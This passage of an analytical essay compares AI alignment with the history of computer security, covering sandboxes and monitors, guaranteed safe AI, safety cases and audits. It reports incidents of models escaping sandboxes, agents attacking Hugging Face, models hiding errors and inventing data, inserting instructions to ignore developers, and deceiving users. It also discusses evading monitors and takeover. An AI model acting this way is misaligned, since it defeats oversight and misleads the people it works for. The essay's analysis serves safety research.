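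CHERI took 12 years to reach a full-speed chip, and 35 years passed between the start of UCLA's kernel project and the seL4 proof. The table applies both timescales to alignment research, starting from either 2016, when Christiano compared AI control with security, or 2024, when a group of researchers proposed "guaranteed safe AI", the alignment programme that most resembles the old work on kernels.

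| Pace | Finish if work began in 2016 | Finish if work began in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CHERI, 12 years | 2028 | 2036 |
| Kernel proof, 35 years | 2051 | 2059 |

Only a programme that began in 2016 and kept CHERI's pace would finish before July 2034. It would still be too late, or barely in time, for the original scenario's forecast of early 2028. However, both forecasts come from the same group, and if superintelligence took until 2060, even the slowest programme in the table would finish first.

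Evidence from late 2026 supports both early and late dates. METR studied how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, less than a year away. Anthropic redacted the part of METR's analysis most relevant to sceptics, which covers what might slow this down.

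Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's records of how their staff use AI to reach the opposite conclusion. He finds that real research tasks are messier than benchmarks, and that the length of task AI could reliably finish at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI Futures forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR may partly be describing different companies.

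Alignment may face a shorter delay than computer security did. Much of the delay in security came from customers who didn't want secure products. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an alignment method that worked might need half a dozen adopters rather than millions. But the kernel researchers had the advantage of written military rules about who could read what, which Bell and LaPadula could turn into mathematics within a few years. Alignment researchers still disagree about whether anyone can write such a specification.

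### What to do about the gap

One response is to start foundational work immediately because it is slow. Even if superintelligence arrived only in 2050, a project as slow as kernel proof should have started in 2015. A better reason is that unfinished security research was often useful. PSOS never became a working system, but SRI's work on capabilities continued in CHERI. The seL4 team's design proof uncovered about 250 bugs before anyone had proved the code. These examples favour theoretical work that would be useful even if nobody finished it.

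Another response is to rely on several defences that need no theory. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's strongest models without live internet access, in restricted environments (sandboxes) surrounded by virtual machines and network barriers. Other software monitors what the models do. Suppose the barriers fail once in 100 attempts and the monitor misses one escape in ten. One attempt in 1,000 then gets past both, provided that the two failures are independent. But a model clever enough to find a hole in the barriers may also know how to avoid the monitor, so the true rate could be much higher.

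Developers could also slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass people until developers show adequate safeguards. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20.

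InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' figures for this measure are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's numbers, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

So far the pauses have been short. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any incident. OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days in September. Such delays help engineers repair a sandbox but do little for a research programme that needs decades. A limit tied to safeguards could give researchers much more time, though OpenAI complains that cautious companies lose ground to their rivals. Ross Anderson's account of software markets predicts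 the same pressure.

Even if AI systems do the alignment research, as the most optimistic response expects, the theory may still come too late, because they would speed up AI development too. Suppose that, at today's pace, the theory needs 20 more years of work and dangerously powerful AI needs eight. If AI doubles the pace of both, the theory takes ten years and the dangerous system takes four. For both to finish at the same time, alignment research would have to speed up two and a half times as much as AI development.

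Mathematics gives some reason for hope. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But mathematicians had agreed since 1859 on what the hypothesis states, and a program could reject any faulty step in the proof, whereas no program can check whether a definition of "aligned" is the right one. If the AI doing the research were badly aligned, people would also have to distrust its answers, much as Karger and Schell's readers had to distrust their compilers.

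### What patching needs

Patch-and-respond works only if somebody notices the failure, people survive it, and they have time to repair it before it happens again. Several of the AI failures disclosed in 2026 met all three conditions.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured part of the network. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitor caught what the barrier failed to stop, which is how layered defence should work. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By comparison, half of the flaws in third-party software components remained after 358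 days. OpenAI can act faster because the models run on machines it controls.

The company also ran its new monitoring on records of the July attack on Hugging Face. It raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the recorded agents could not adapt to the new monitoring. Jailbreak defences also did well on recorded attacks until Nasr and colleagues tried attacks that adapted.

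Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring at about 20 percent more computing for the activity being watched. Users of capability machines or early kernels would find that overhead familiar, but OpenAI accepted it within weeks of an embarrassing attack, which fits Lampson's view that people pay for security once they have been hurt.

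Some failures are harder to notice. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, models concealed mistakes and invented missing data while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. A later model put instructions to ignore its developers in 27 of its own summaries. People caught these cases, but nobody can count the ones they missed. The table sorts some real and hypothetical failures by the three conditions.

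| Failure | Would people notice? | Would they survive it? | Could they repair it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its sandbox to look something up | Usually, with good monitoring | Yes | Yes, by stopping it |
| A model hides errors in its work | Only if somebody checks | Yes, if little depends on the work | Yes, once found |
| Thieves copy a powerful model | Perhaps | Depends on what it can do | No, because no patch reaches their copies |
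| A model misbehaves only after a rare trigger | Not before the trigger | Depends on its powers | Perhaps not |
| A system takes control from its overseers | Perhaps too late | Perhaps not | No |

Patching is therefore a reasonable plan for most of today's failures but a poor one for those in the last three rows. Patching becomes a worse plan as models gain ability and access, because a mistake that wastes a chatbot user's afternoon may be irreversible in a system that runs a power grid. Developers can keep more failures in the upper rows by limiting what a model can access, even without a theory of its goals.

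### Guaranteed safe AI

For the lower rows, some researchers want proof. *Guaranteed safe AI* was the proposal of David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that AI above some level of risk should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems, and that its developers should have to supply the evidence. Their approach has three parts:

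- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification within the world model.

Suppose an AI designs the controller for a reservoir's gates. The world model is a set of equations that predict the water level from the rainfall and the position of the gates. The specification is that the level must never exceed ten metres. The verifier then proves that the controller meets this specification for any rainfall up to a stated limit. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the proof covers the design itself.

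The Anderson panel's kernel had the same attraction, since it made the trustworthiness of the other software much less important. It also had the same weakness, because a proof covers only what people wrote down. For example, if the equations leave out landslides, the proof remains valid even when a landslide blocks a gate and the valley floods.

An assistant that writes e-mail is much harder to model and specify than a reservoir. No equations predict how its readers will react, and nobody has a formula for "does not mislead". Rando and colleagues' work on jailbreaks shows that even harmful text is hard to define. Pope would object differently, since he thinks models can learn decent behaviour from examples without anyone writing it down. Neither was writing about this proposal, but both objections are relevant to it.

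Dalrymple and colleagues expect their approach to be feasible and to stay competitive with AI that has no safety guarantees. The computer security cases make the second claim more doubtful than the first. seL4 was fast and formally verified, but it still had few users. Guaranteed safe AI looks most promising where the surroundings are simple and the buyer bears the losses from failure, as with power equipment or aircraft. It is much less likely to produce a safe general assistant before 2034.

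### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, which is a lower standard than proof. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to build or release.

In September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

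1. The training team writes the case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another employee writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review both documents, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If somebody finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new vulnerability, the company pauses the runs it affects.

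This avoids some of the Orange Book's mistakes. OpenAI's documents are supposed to come before training. Orange Book ratings went out of date with each release, but here a new flaw suspends the approval. The dissent is also a cheap way to find errors, since somebody is paid to look for them.

The weak point is who decides, because the team that wants the run writes the case for it, and the people who can veto it work for a company racing its competitors. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted the guidelines would be enough but thought a company that fully carried them out would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

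There is one sign that OpenAI will accept delays. In the same week it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model deceived users more often than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. By November it said it was using safety cases and that they were slowing its releases. But outsiders cannot read the safety cases, so they get little assurance from them.

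### Audits of AI developers

Two plans would bring in outside reviewers. Illinois Senate Bill 315, passed in July 2026, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The other plan is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The signatories agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

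| | Orange Book | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The Pentagon | Mostly the developer, in its own safety framework | The companies, at regular meetings |
| Who examines | A government centre | An auditor the developer hires | An auditor or evaluator the company works with |
| Who pays | The government | The developer | Not specified |
| Result | A rating that buyers can compare | A report on compliance | Reports to a board committee |

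The Illinois law addresses part of the problem that Ross Anderson found in European evaluations, where manufacturers looked for the most lenient laboratory. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that an auditor's pay cannot depend on its findings and that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. But a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year, so auditors who want to keep a client have a reason to be lenient.

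The scope of the audit matters more, and law firms describe it differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit covers the Act's obligations generally, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits it to the section on the developer's own safety framework. On the narrower reading, a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

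The law does give auditors unredacted documents, and it requires them to have technical expertise in AI safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has about a year and a half to develop that expertise. The Orange Book's centre always lacked the technical expertise it needed for its own evaluations.

The accord is vaguer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, objects that it also doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means, so two companies could claim the same compliance after very different examinations. She has an interest in stricter rules, but buyers had a similar difficulty with the Common Criteria's protection profiles. The opposite danger is that officials set detailed rules too early, as the Orange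 Book's drafters did, and then have to defend rules they know to be wrong. Requirements for access, independence and publication seem safer to settle now than technical tests, which will change with the models.

OpenAI's first outside assessments under the accord show how much such work depends on access. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, and Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about unreleased models. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although Altman had promised outsiders access like an employee's.

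Anthropic gave METR something closer to that but withheld its models' designs because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Karger and Schell, by contrast, could read the Multics source code and publish what they found.

Apollo's assignment is still better than a checklist in one respect, because Apollo will test four stated claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not tried to undermine the company's safeguards during internal use. A single recorded attempt would refute that claim, and Herley and van Oorschot wanted security research to make claims that could be refuted. AI auditors' conclusions will also need to be compared with what later goes wrong. The same kind of comparison discredited the Orange Book's lower ratings. OpenAI's new rule of publishing simple incidents within six business days could supply part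 of the record, if other companies adopt it and nobody leaves out the embarrassing cases.
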